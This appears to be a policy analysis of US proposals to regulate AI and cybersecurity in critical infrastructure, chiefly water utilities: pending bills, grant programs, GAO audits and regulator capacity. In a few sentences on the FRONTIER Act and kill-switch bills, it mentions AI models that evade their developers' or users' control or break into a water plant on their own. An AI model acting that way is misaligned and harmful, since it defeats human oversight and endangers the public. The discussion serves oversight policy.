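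The bill authorizes $300 million a year from 2027 through 2032 to help drinking water systems find and fix weaknesses. States would have to prioritize the systems most in need of staff, expertise or other resources. An authorization only permits later spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year. Split evenly among the country's community water systems, the $300 million would come to about $6,000 each per year. The money would go to utilities, and EPA inspectors would also need a budget. Sen. Schiff's office lists another $300 million for wastewater plants, of which the new requirements would cover only those serving more than 10,000 people.

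According to Sen. Schiff's office, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks to CISA left out systems owned by states and local governments, which make up the vast majority of the sector. The bill would improve information about attacks by covering these systems and requiring CISA and the EPA to share what they learn.

Under Schiff's bill, inspectors could check who has access to an AI control system and how well the utility has protected it. But the bill's definition of a cybersecurity incident is nearly the same as Crawford's, so it also fails to cover a secure model that makes bad decisions.

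The drinking water part of the bill also sets no deadline for the standards, although it gives the EPA one year for the rules on state enforcement and two years for measures of the sector's progress.

### A national body for AI

Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates called for central AI bodies in an essay on August 26, 2026. *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model* (Howse, 2026) reports that he wants national bodies that can set AI priorities across government, because individual regulators could overlook risks that span several sectors. According to Axios, these bodies would coordinate areas including national security, employment, education, taxation and health, and Gates also wants an international organization with features of nuclear inspection.

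Under this proposal, a national body would coordinate regulators and leave most inspections to others. It could notice, for example, that the water and food regulators were worried about the same vendor. The government could also keep its sector agencies. Howse notes that Britain recently moved its AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, and still relies on sector regulators.

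Members of Congress have proposed bodies with stronger powers over "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing Commerce Department office, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Large developers would have to plan for the risks of new models before releasing them and report serious incidents. Trahan's office describes CAISI's own standards, on subjects such as model tampering and threats from suppliers, as voluntary. A utility could use them when choosing an AI product.

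The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that had brought Trahan "significant pushback", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license outside organizations to assess the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one.

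*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the post of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. But the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days. Giving the work to a new office does not solve the capacity problem and may worsen it at first.

The newest proposals go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them on December 4: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally backed; Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval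 before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to federal safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office. The act would set minimum requirements for the companies that build the most powerful models, not for every plant that uses AI.

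None of these bills has become law, and they too will lapse in January. The administration has begun to centralize some oversight on its own. The president's new AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Would these bills reach a water plant?

The Great American AI Act draft would mostly not cover operators of critical infrastructure. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft leaves most "deployers", the organizations, such as water utilities, that use AI without developing it, outside its direct scope. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. Many electricity companies earn more than that, but they don't train frontier models.

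The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the House in July, shows how wide the gap is. It defines a frontier model as one that has a broad training set, produces general output, can be adapted to many tasks and was trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A hypothetical chlorine-dosing model might have a million adjustable numbers and be trained with 100 passes through ten years of readings, taken once a minute. By a common rule of thumb, this training would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. The bill's threshold is about 30 billion times higher, and the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it.

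Now suppose the utility rents a frontier model from a large AI company and lets the model choose the dose. The utility would still have no duties under the bill, but the company would have some, including publishing a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. The utility or the EPA could use that report to check whether running equipment was among the intended uses.

A utility that fine-tuned a very large, freely available model might arguably be an exception and become a "frontier developer", because the bill also counts the computing that went into the original model. Even then it would have few duties, chiefly to report critical safety incidents, because the heavier ones apply only to groups of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

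The definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger problem. The harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a model that helps somebody make a weapon, that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user. A frontier model that broke into a water plant by itself could meet this definition. If the same model were running the plant and misjudged the water quality, it probably wouldn't, even if hundreds of people fell seriously ill.

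The SAFE AI Act might do a little more. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a town harmed by an AI error might be able to sue the developer. This liability would give developers a reason to restrict risky uses, but the Act would do nothing about a small specialized model from an industrial software company.

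Central powers over developers could also cause difficulties for operators. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That seems sensible for a model that is attacking computers, but if a pipeline company depends on the same model to set its pressures, an emergency shutdown decided in Washington or San Francisco would create a crisis in the company's control room. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act provides for notice to the developer before a suspension, where time allows, but does not mention the developer's customers.

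That version of the bill would also make the Commerce Department's orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The NRC could presumably still cite ordinary reactor safety to forbid a reactor owner from using a model. In an emergency, though, its lawyers might have to work out which ground the NRC was acting on.

Under the July bill, states could keep regulating the use and deployment of AI and could set rules for the AI they buy and use themselves, according to the office of Rep. Trahan. A state could therefore require its water utilities to test a dosing model, but the bill would not help the state find anyone able to judge the test.

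### One minimum for very different plants

One objection to any common minimum is that one set of rules fits no sector well. A village water system couldn't meet a requirement strict enough for a reactor, and a requirement it could meet would add nothing at the reactor. Detailed rules would fail in this way. For example, no single limit on how often a model may be wrong would work, because a wrong demand forecast and a wrong valve setting have such different results.

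A common minimum could instead set a duty and let each agency set the specific limit. For example, a rule could require that people be able to regain control of the equipment before an AI error causes harm. A water plant with full storage tanks might have several hours. On a pipeline, a pressure surge can do damage within minutes or less, so the operator would need an automatic cutoff that does not depend on the model. Each regulator would decide what evidence was enough to show compliance, and would need to know the systems it regulates well to do so. A common minimum therefore can't replace expertise in the agencies, because an agency without it would end up collecting signed forms it couldn't evaluate.

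Schiff's bill requires the EPA to consider how much water systems vary in capacity and risk, and allows separate standards for categories based on either one. These two criteria can conflict. A standard based on capacity would require less of a utility with one part-time operator, yet the case for a minimum is that such utilities need more protection. The grants would help narrow the gap between capacity and need if Congress funded them.

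For AI, it would make more sense to base the tiers on what the system can do. A small utility whose model changes the chemical dose in closed-loop control needs much more attention than a large one whose model only drafts maintenance schedules. The NRC's tentative scale of autonomy works along these lines, and other agencies could adopt the idea without having the NRC's engineering staff.

The least burdensome common requirement would be for every operator to give its regulator a list of the equipment that learned models control, who supplied each model, and whether a person approves its choices. A small utility could complete the list in an afternoon, and the regulator would not need an AI specialist to read it. If CISA could see all the lists, it could find every plant in the country that used a faulty product, which no agency can do now.

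## The case for helping operators first

A rural water system may have nobody with time to fill in even a form that takes one afternoon. Tisdale (2026), in *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale*, told a House subcommittee that most of these systems depend on one operator, who treats the water and also has to drive, read meters and take phone calls. That operator may have a part-time helper but has no IT department.

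People who would help operators first think the worst shortage is in plants like these. Even if Congress gave the EPA a hundred more specialists and all the legal power it wanted, a town of 2,000 would still have no security engineer. According to Tisdale, the country has too few security engineers to staff every small utility, and they would not move to such towns anyway. Ordinary operators are also getting scarcer, since 57 percent of those in rural water systems plan to retire within ten years. Tisdale, who has consulted for the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), argues that mandates without help "push security risk onto the communities least equipped to absorb it".

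### Most systems are small, but most customers use large ones

Community water systems, which serve the same residents all year, supply about 324 million people. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service with Tisdale's estimate that 91 percent of these systems serve fewer than 10,000 people.

| People served by the system | Number of systems | Share of customers | Average customers per system |
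|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 or fewer | about 40,100 (81%) | 7% | about 570 |
| 3,301 to 9,999 | about 5,000 (10%) | 9% | about 5,900 |
| 10,000 or more | about 4,500 (9%) | 84% | about 61,000 |

A rule for systems that serve more than 3,300 people would apply to about 9,400 utilities and cover 93 percent of customers. Extending it to every system would add 40,100 utilities to reach the other 7 percent. Inspecting each system once every five years, at 50 visits per inspector per year, would take about 38 inspectors for the larger systems and about 200 for all of them.

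The cost to the utilities is even more uneven. If a security engineer costs $120,000 a year, an average system in the largest group would pay about $2 per customer for one, and an average system in the smallest group would pay about $210.

Helping operators first is right for the smallest systems, such as one serving a town of 2,000, but that doesn't justify excusing a city of 200,000, which can afford an engineer. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, 2026) recommends roughly this division, with stronger defenses for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones.

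Counting customers understates how much some small systems matter. More than 400 military installations depend on civilian water systems, many of them rural, according to Tisdale. And the 7 percent are still about 23 million people.

### Grants without money

Congress has created several programs to help water utilities with security but has left some of them unfunded. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has not set aside money for the cybersecurity help it authorized in 2018, which was open to systems of every size, or for the advanced technology grants it authorized in 2021. Congress did fund an emergency aid program, and that money went to the water crisis in Jackson, Mississippi, and to hurricane damage. Since fiscal year 2023 it has also funded grants for protection against natural hazards and cyberattacks, but only for systems serving at least 10,000 people, which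 excludes the utilities that most need an engineer.

Small towns can seek money from a general cybersecurity program for state and local governments, but Tisdale, who helped design it at the White House, now says it falls short for rural water. Utilities compete for this money with schools, health departments and transportation agencies. A town has to pay a share of the cost, spend the money first and claim it back later, and it helps to have a professional grant writer.

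The EPA also gives free advice and assessments. It found weaknesses at 277 water systems last year and worked with the utilities to fix them, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026). That is about one in 180 community water systems.

A bill in the Senate would authorize more. The U.S. Senate's *Water Resources Development Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4949, deals largely with rivers and harbors but also renews the EPA's water programs. It would write cybersecurity into several of them for the first time, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *WRDA 2026 Section by Section* gives the yearly sums for 2027 through 2030:

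- $40 million to renew the grants for systems serving 10,000 people or more
- $25 million for a resilience program that would now cover cybersecurity
- $15 million for digital technology at publicly owned systems that are rural or critically short of water
- $15 million for training workers, which could now include cybersecurity
- $10 million to help utilities take part in WaterISAC, the industry's center for sharing warnings about threats

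These add up to $105 million a year, but utilities could spend much of it on things other than security, such as flood protection. Only the $10 million for WaterISAC is entirely for security. That money would address a weakness, the center's low membership. Corman (2026) told the same subcommittee in *Research-Driven Resilience* that only about 420 community water systems, fewer than 1 percent, belong to it.

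The Senate committee approved S. 4949 unanimously, and the official record shows no action since the committee reported it on July 15. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Water Resources Development Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 9497, was listed for a floor vote in mid-September. The Senate bill adds renewals of the drinking water programs, according to Infrastructure Report Card's *Congress Advances WRDA 2026 Water Infrastructure Bills* (2026), so the renewals would have to survive negotiations with the House. Both bills lapse in January. Even if S. 4949 passes, its programs could go unfunded, as the 2018 and 2021 programs did.

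### Volunteers and traveling experts

After this summer's attacks on water systems, state and federal lawmakers proposed new funding, according to *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026). Meanwhile, DEF CON Franklin, a project of the DEF CON hacker conference, the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association, has sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states since late 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They replace default passwords, map networks and help write plans for responding to an attack. In Wilder, Idaho, which has about 1,500 people, the superintendent of public works has started teaching neighboring towns what she learned from her volunteer.

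Franklin also looked at the services that security companies offer water utilities for free, and found most of them useless to small utilities. Jake Braun, the project's founder, called these services "free like a puppy". Some required the utility to buy an expensive device first, and others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret.

In August, Franklin began paying companies to monitor the networks of utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, and Maryland's cybersecurity program is helping to sign up rural utilities. The monitoring should catch some attacks, but someone has to read the alerts. Cybersecurity Dive describes a utility with two employees, one of whom also had to run the town's Fourth of July parade. A utility can ask a Franklin volunteer for help with a problem, but Braun hopes to add tens of thousands of utilities and says the federal government will eventually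 have to pay.

One way to help operators would be to fund more circuit riders, experts who travel between rural water systems to give technical help. In 2022 there were 147 of them for almost 70,000 rural water organizations, or about one for every 480, according to CyberSecurity Magazine (2022). Tisdale wants $25 million a year for five years to add riders who specialize in cybersecurity. At $120,000 each, that would pay for about 210 people, each looking after about 190 of the smallest systems. Allowing for travel, a system might get one day a year. In that day, a good rider could disconnect an exposed controller from the internet and show the operator how to run the pumps by hand, but nobody could supervise an AI control system by visiting once a year.

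### Two plans for free AI

AI might supply some of the missing expertise more cheaply than people can. The administration and members of Congress have each proposed a trial of AI for defending computers.

The White House launched Project Watershed 250 in Texas on August 31. For six months, 13 companies, including Microsoft and Google, will provide free security and AI services to water utilities (Sabin, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, 2026). The state's cybersecurity agency runs the project, with the EPA and CISA as partners. In *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026), Texas Cyber Command promises hands-on help with repairs as well as assessments, which should make the offer more useful than a free software license. But Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, and the project depends on volunteered services and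 has no significant budget.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, H.R. 10519, would publicly fund a separate trial. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it in September with cosponsors from both parties. CISA would buy access to advanced AI models and give it to operators for free, along with technical help, so they could find and fix security weaknesses. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal...* (Starks, 2026) reports that the bill would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031 and give priority to nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators.

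Operators in every sector could apply for the money. Even if all of it went to the smallest water systems, each would get about $500 a year. That might buy a useful amount of use of a model, but very little technical help. This bill, too, lapses in January.

Such a model could help a small utility. Its operator could describe the plant's equipment and learn that the controller on the main pump is open to the internet and still has its factory password. The model could explain, step by step, how to fix both problems. Much of this knowledge is general, and the operator may only need a patient explanation. Tisdale wants the EPA to develop tools of this kind that work for a single operator on a slow rural connection.

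A flaw in the controller's software is harder to fix, because the manufacturer has to write the patch. Corman complained in May that no maker of industrial control systems was in Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Anthropic's Mythos model so that they could find flaws before attackers did. Once a patch exists, someone still has to install it and make sure the pump restarts.

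### A system that nobody at the plant can supervise

A utility that can't hire a security engineer may soon be unable to hire an operator either. When its only experienced operator retires, it might buy an AI control system that sets the chlorine dose and sends alarms to a contractor two counties away. We have little evidence on how many small utilities have done this, but the retirements give utilities a reason to buy these systems and vendors a reason to offer them.

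The purchase could look like a success for years. The retired operator knew roughly what dose the river needed after a storm and would have questioned a strange number, but a part-time successor who has only ever watched the model set the dose may not. The successor may also lack good records, since consultants often install equipment at water utilities and leave without documenting it, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Corman adds that much new equipment connects to the internet by default and that some of it may have no manual backup.

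Corman's rule for such equipment is "If you can't afford to protect it, then you can't afford to connect it." Similarly, a utility that can't afford staff to check an AI model's choices shouldn't let the model run the equipment in a closed loop, though it could still use the model for advice.

Aid programs could make this problem worse. The digital technology grants in S. 4949 would help rural utilities install equipment that they would then have to maintain. Congress could require any utility that buys control equipment with a grant to keep a way to run the plant by hand and to practice using it. Defending a plant can also affect how it runs. Gottheimer's bill covers fixing weaknesses as well as finding them, and an AI model that changed a controller's settings to close a security hole could stop a pump by mistake.

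### Help reaches the willing

Voluntary help goes to utilities that ask for it, and those that don't ask may be in the worst condition. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a Microsoft-sponsored trial that offered free training and coaching to up to 200 utilities. Staff phoned more than 1,100 utilities, but only a handful of those started the course. Recruiting through water associations worked better, but in total 72 utilities started and 43 finished.

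The institute concludes that coaching made a large difference, but the trial is not good evidence for that. The institute reports that 76.7 percent of the utilities with a coach finished, against 23.3 percent of those without. These figures appear to be shares of the 43 utilities that finished, because they add up to 100 and match 33 and 10 of the 43. If so, 10 of the 12 utilities without a coach finished, a higher rate than the 33 of 60 with one. The 12 chose to work alone and may have been more capable from the start, so coaching could still be valuable.

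Supporters of helping operators first reply that most of the missing utilities are short of time and would accept help that came with enough labor. That is plausible. Among the 57 people who answered the institute's survey, the most common reasons for not acting on the training were a lack of security staff (26) and a lack of money (24). Some utilities left Franklin because they had lead pipes to deal with. But the utilities that dropped out of the institute's course did not explain why, and even less is known about those that never answered the phone.

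A better response is to build on duties operators already have. Many must earn continuing education credits to keep their state licenses. New York now gives wastewater operators four hours of credit for the institute's course, after one operator submitted a certificate and asked for credit. A state could also require a few hours on security and on when to switch an automatic system off. This would reach operators who never volunteer for training, though it would impose a new requirement on them.

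Someone would still have to check the plants. Circuit riders could do some of the checking, since they already visit, but utilities might stop inviting them if they reported violations. It would be safer to keep inspection separate from help and to start with the help. A state could offer every small utility a visit in the first two years and start enforcing a short list of requirements in the third. By then it would know which utilities had never accepted a visit and could send its few inspectors to those.

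## How far the agencies differ, according to the GAO

People who would leave AI to the existing agencies assume that those agencies can regulate it, while supporters of a common minimum standard assume that some are much weaker than others. Most of the public evidence on both points comes from the GAO. The lead agencies' early 2024 assessments of AI risk all had the same shortcomings, but the agencies differ widely in what they can legally require of operators.

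### How GAO audits an agency

GAO answers to Congress rather than to the president, and its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. Three members of the House requested its 2024 review of the EPA's work on water cybersecurity, and the 2021 statute on lead agencies required a review of how those agencies were carrying out their duties. The comptroller general can also open a review without a request, as happened with its review of AI.

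GAO's auditors first look for a standard, usually in laws and guidance that already apply to the agency. They compare the agency's documents with that standard, interview officials and send the agency a draft for comment. The final report includes recommendations, and GAO then publishes updates on whether the agency has followed them. GAO can't force an agency to act, and an agency that agrees with a recommendation but does nothing risks little more than uncomfortable questions at a hearing.

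### Seventeen assessments of AI risk

For its AI review, published in December 2024, GAO used federal guidance on managing risk to choose six activities that every AI risk assessment should include. It then graded the 17 assessments that the lead agencies had sent to DHS in January 2024. An assessment fully addressed an activity if it covered every element, and partly addressed it if it covered at least one but not all. The table shows GAO's results.

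| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it | How the others fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method, including sources and assumptions | 15 of 17 | 2 left out some of the details |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 of 17 | None fell short |
| Identify the risks, including threats, weaknesses, likelihood and size of harm | 0 of 17 | 16 covered some of these elements and 1 covered none |
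| Rate each risk by its likelihood and size of harm | 0 of 17 | None measured both |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 of 17 | 1 identified none |
| Match those safeguards to the risks | 0 of 17 | 7 did so in part and 10 not at all |

Most of the assessments described threats, weaknesses and possible harm, but only one estimated how likely anything was to happen. Some of the safeguards were sensible, such as one agency's proposal to test AI systems, keep backups and install a kill switch in case an attacker took over the AI. Another agency wrote that it had several strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name them.

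Of the 18 industry councils that answered a GAO questionnaire, 17 reported that their lead agency had asked for their views on the risks of AI.

### Why a rating needs both likelihood and harm

An agency that leaves out likelihood can't compare the expected costs of different AI uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a water utility's billing chatbot gives customers 100 bad answers a year, and each costs about $100 to put right, for a total of about $10,000 a year. The utility also has a model that sets the chlorine dose in closed-loop control. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model causes a serious overdose, which would cost $5 million, so the expected cost is $50,000 a year.

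A neighboring utility uses the same dosing model, but only for advice. An operator checks each suggestion and catches nearly all the bad ones, so the chance of an overdose is one in 2,000, and the expected cost is $2,500 a year.

An agency that looked only at the size of the harm would treat the two dosing systems as equally dangerous, although one is 20 times as risky. If it looked only at how often things go wrong, it would worry most about the chatbot.

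The agency also couldn't give either utility good advice about safeguards. Suppose an automatic cutoff that doesn't depend on the model costs $20,000 a year and would prevent nine overdoses in ten. It would reduce the first utility's losses by an average of $45,000 a year and the second's by only $2,250, so the first should buy it and the second should probably spend the money on something else. GAO similarly gave the missing ratings as one reason that no assessment fully matched safeguards to risks.

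In 2024, though, an agency would have had to invent its likelihood estimates too. David Hinchman, who led the review, explained in GAO's 2024 podcast *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* that agencies had little history to draw on and were only starting to keep records. An exact percentage would have implied more precision than so little data could support.

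The agencies could still have ranked likelihood roughly. In August 2024 CISA issued a new template that suggested percentages or rankings, and an agency can tell without accident statistics that a bad dose is less likely to reach customers when somebody checks it first. By leaving likelihood out entirely, the agencies lost the distinction between checked and unchecked AI decisions, which matters more than almost any other for AI that runs physical equipment.

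### The template as a common cause

The agencies' marks line up with what the original template and guidance covered. These documents included the method, the uses of AI and the ways to reduce risk, but according to GAO they left out the likelihood of each risk, risk ratings and the matching of safeguards to risks. The agencies earned 48 of a possible 51 full marks on the activities that the template covered well, and none of 51 on the others. Most lead agencies told the auditors that they had followed the DHS material.

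The review is weak evidence that capacity is uneven. The assessments all fell short on material that the template left out, so those results can't show which agencies are more capable. On the material that the template did cover, at least 14 of the 17 assessments got full marks, so they hardly differed there either.

GAO's grading could also hide differences between the assessments. An assessment that covered three of the four elements of risk got the same grade as one that covered a single element. Because the assessments may contain sensitive information, GAO did not link its findings to particular sectors, so nobody outside government can check whether water did worse than energy.

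The 17 assessments were not all independent of one another, because nearly half came from CISA, the agency that had issued the template. CISA is the lead agency for eight of the 16 sectors, including nuclear power. The NRC and FERC are not lead agencies and received no grade, so the GAO's review did not cover two of the regulators with the most power over physical plants.

The template only partly excuses the agencies. Likelihood is a basic part of risk assessment, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a guide to risk assessment in 2012. An agency with experienced risk analysts might have noticed the gap and filled it. One assessment included likelihoods, and seven began matching safeguards to risks. These may have come from more capable agencies, but the names were withheld, so all seven could have come from CISA.

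The agencies also had little time. Biden's order gave them 90 days, and GAO reports that CISA sent the template in December 2023, less than two months before the deadline. A poor assessment therefore does not prove that an agency could not have written a good one with more time.

Capacity to assess AI risk was probably low everywhere in early 2024, and the lead agencies seem to have depended heavily on CISA for instructions. They had also depended on CISA when carrying out the 2021 statute. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), GAO's review of that work, reports that officials for 10 of the 16 sectors said they were waiting for CISA's guidance before taking on some of their new duties.

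The agencies' dependence on the template suggests both a benefit and a risk of proposals for a central authority. A good template would have improved all 17 assessments at once, but this one's omissions carried over into almost all of them, and few agencies corrected it.

### What DHS did next

DHS agreed to fix its guidance and expected to finish by March 31, 2025. Its August 2024 template had already closed most of the gaps, though the GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood or risk ratings.

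The work then stalled. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which ended the yearly assessments that the template was for. In March he ordered a review of infrastructure policy that covered National Security Memorandum 22, which Biden had issued in April 2024. In it, Biden made CISA the national coordinator for infrastructure security and directed agencies to set minimum security requirements within and across sectors. The memorandum was probably the closest the federal government had come to adopting a common minimum.

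DHS told GAO that it had paused work under the memorandum during the review and did not expect final guidance for the agencies until June 2026. The agencies would then need more time to plan and carry out the work. In February 2026, GAO listed the recommendation as open, and DHS aimed to complete it by March 31, 2027, two years after the date it first promised.

The president's review was due within 180 days, but more than a year after the order, the administration had not publicly proposed or issued any changes, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee in May.

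In 2023, GAO recommended that CISA set dates for the guidance that the lead agencies were waiting for. GAO reports that CISA agreed but later cited the same pause and gave the same completion date, March 31, 2027. That date is more than six years after the statute creating the duties became law.

### What the lead agencies reported about themselves

The 2023 review covers the differences between agencies in more detail than the AI review does. The auditors asked all nine lead agencies the same written questions and sorted the answers by sector.

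Officials for 11 of the 16 sectors said it was a problem that companies' participation in their programs is voluntary. Some lead agencies also regulate their sectors and can therefore demand certain information, but companies in those sectors may still decline to take part in the lead agency's programs. The General Services Administration and the Federal Protective Service, which share responsibility for government buildings, told GAO that before the 2021 statute they could not require anyone to supply information for a risk assessment.

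Funding and staffing also varied. Officials for six sectors reported that a lack of dedicated resources had already caused trouble. When an agency has no separate budget for protecting a sector, its employees do that work alongside their main jobs. Officials for 13 sectors planned to ask for more resources. CISA thought its funding would be enough for its eight sectors if it kept a recent increase. The Food and Drug Administration, which helps lead the food and agriculture sector, suggested that CISA could help it work out how many employees it needed, a figure that would make it easier to request the right budget.

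These answers are the agencies' own opinions, so counting complaints is a poor way to rank the agencies' capacity. An agency that plans to do little may be satisfied with a small staff that a more serious agency might complain about.

Only the EPA reported that it tracked and assessed the effectiveness of its work as a lead agency. Officials for nine other sectors collected some feedback from companies but did not formally track their own effectiveness. This goes against the usual picture of the sectors, because the EPA has little legal power over water cybersecurity.

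The review also covered 88 recommendations GAO had made on related subjects since 2013. By December 2022, the agencies had carried out 27 of them.

Some of the unfinished recommendations concerned the electricity sector, which is supposed to be among the best regulated. In 2019 GAO found that the Energy Department had not fully analyzed the cybersecurity risks to the grid, and that FERC had not evaluated what would happen if someone attacked many scattered sites at once. The full set of cybersecurity standards applies only to grid systems above a certain threshold, but losing fifty small sites together could be as bad as losing a large one. A bad update to an AI model that all fifty used could have the same effect without any attacker. Both agencies agreed with the recommendations, and GAO described their work as still under way at the end of 2022.

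In 2018, the GAO found that the TSA was short of staff for pipeline security and that its method of ranking pipelines by risk dated from 2014. The GAO recommended better data and an independent check. The TSA agreed at first, but in 2022 it asked the GAO to close both recommendations without any action, arguing that they would do little for security. The TSA may have been right, since a better ranking does not protect a pipeline, but a regulator with few inspectors needs some way to decide where to send them.

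### What the EPA can and can't require

The water review shows the difference in legal power most clearly. Larger drinking water systems must assess their own risks and write an emergency plan. But the law does not require the EPA or the states to collect or review the assessments, and it does not require utilities to carry out the plans, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024).

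Wastewater is even less regulated in this respect. The Clean Water Act does not require the country's roughly 16,500 publicly owned treatment plants to assess the risk of a cyberattack or write an emergency plan. A plant needs a permit that limits what it releases into a river, so a regulator would learn of a serious failure, but only after the pollution was in the water.

In 2023 the EPA interpreted existing laws to require cybersecurity assessments at drinking water systems, but it gave up after seven months of legal trouble. It has since relied mainly on cooperation. Utilities have other expenses, and GAO found that they put the rules on clean and safe water first because cybersecurity is voluntary. That is a sensible choice for a utility with a tight budget, and the utility would have the same reason to give voluntary advice on testing AI a lower priority.

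The EPA had also never combined its work on threats, weaknesses and consequences into one assessment of the whole sector, and it had no strategy based on one. The auditors made four recommendations, and the EPA agreed with them all. By the spring of 2026 GAO recorded the following progress:

- The EPA had published a risk assessment for the sector in January 2025, and GAO closed that recommendation as implemented.
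- The same document contained a plan for managing the risks, so GAO also closed the recommendation on strategy.
- The EPA had studied its legal powers and found serious gaps in what it could require of wastewater plants and small drinking water systems. It had drawn up proposals for new laws, but the recommendation stayed open because the gaps remained.
- The EPA had not yet sent its self-assessment tool, which utilities use to judge their own risks, to outside experts for review. It planned to complete the review in late 2026.

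The EPA responded to auditors faster than DHS did, even though the EPA has a weak legal position and DHS coordinates the other agencies. The EPA published the assessment and the plan in about five months, while DHS has delayed its AI guidance by two years. However, the EPA finished before the change of administration that disrupted the work at DHS.

The gap in legal authority remains, because only Congress can close it. Hinchman told the subcommittee in May that it was not yet clear how much the EPA's efforts would improve security, since they still depended on utilities' cooperation. The EPA's efforts also depend on help from CISA, and DHS proposed to cut the budget for CISA's work with operators and lead agencies by about 65 percent in fiscal year 2027.

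Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, reported in September that representatives of three other sectors had described conflicting and redundant rules that made their jobs much harder. A company might have to report the same attack to several agencies in different ways, while a wastewater plant has no federal duty even to consider whether an attack could happen. Adding another rule for every sector would help the wastewater plant but could increase the company's burden, unless the new rule replaced some of the old ones.

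### Electricity, nuclear, pipelines and water compared

The next table compares four sectors on the five parts of regulator capacity. It covers the lead agencies and the bodies that can impose binding requirements on operators.

| | Electricity | Nuclear | Pipelines | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Under the Federal Power Act, FERC can make NERC's standards binding on the high-voltage grid | Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC licenses reactors and can order changes or a shutdown | By statute, the TSA can issue security directives and PHMSA can set safety rules | GAO: larger drinking water systems must assess cyber risks, but wastewater plants need not |
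| Skilled staff | Unknown | Nextgov/FCW names a data scientist who has led the NRC's AI work; total unknown | GAO found a shortage at the TSA in 2018; current level unknown | Rep. Amo called the EPA understaffed, according to Water Online; number unknown |
| Information | GAO: in 2019 the Energy Department had not fully analyzed cyber risks to the grid | NRC rules make owners analyze changes to the plant; number of AI uses unknown | GAO: in 2018 the TSA's risk ranking did not reflect current threats | GAO: EPA officials thought voluntary participation left them short of information |
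| Inspection and enforcement | NERC's regional bodies audit companies, and fines can exceed $1 million a day | The NRC stations full-time inspectors at every reactor site | By statute, the TSA can fine companies that break its directives; inspection rate unknown | GAO: states usually enforce drinking water rules, but nobody has to review the risk assessments |
| Money | NERC charges the industry for its work; spending on AI oversight unknown | NRC fees on licensees cover most of its budget; spending on AI oversight unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

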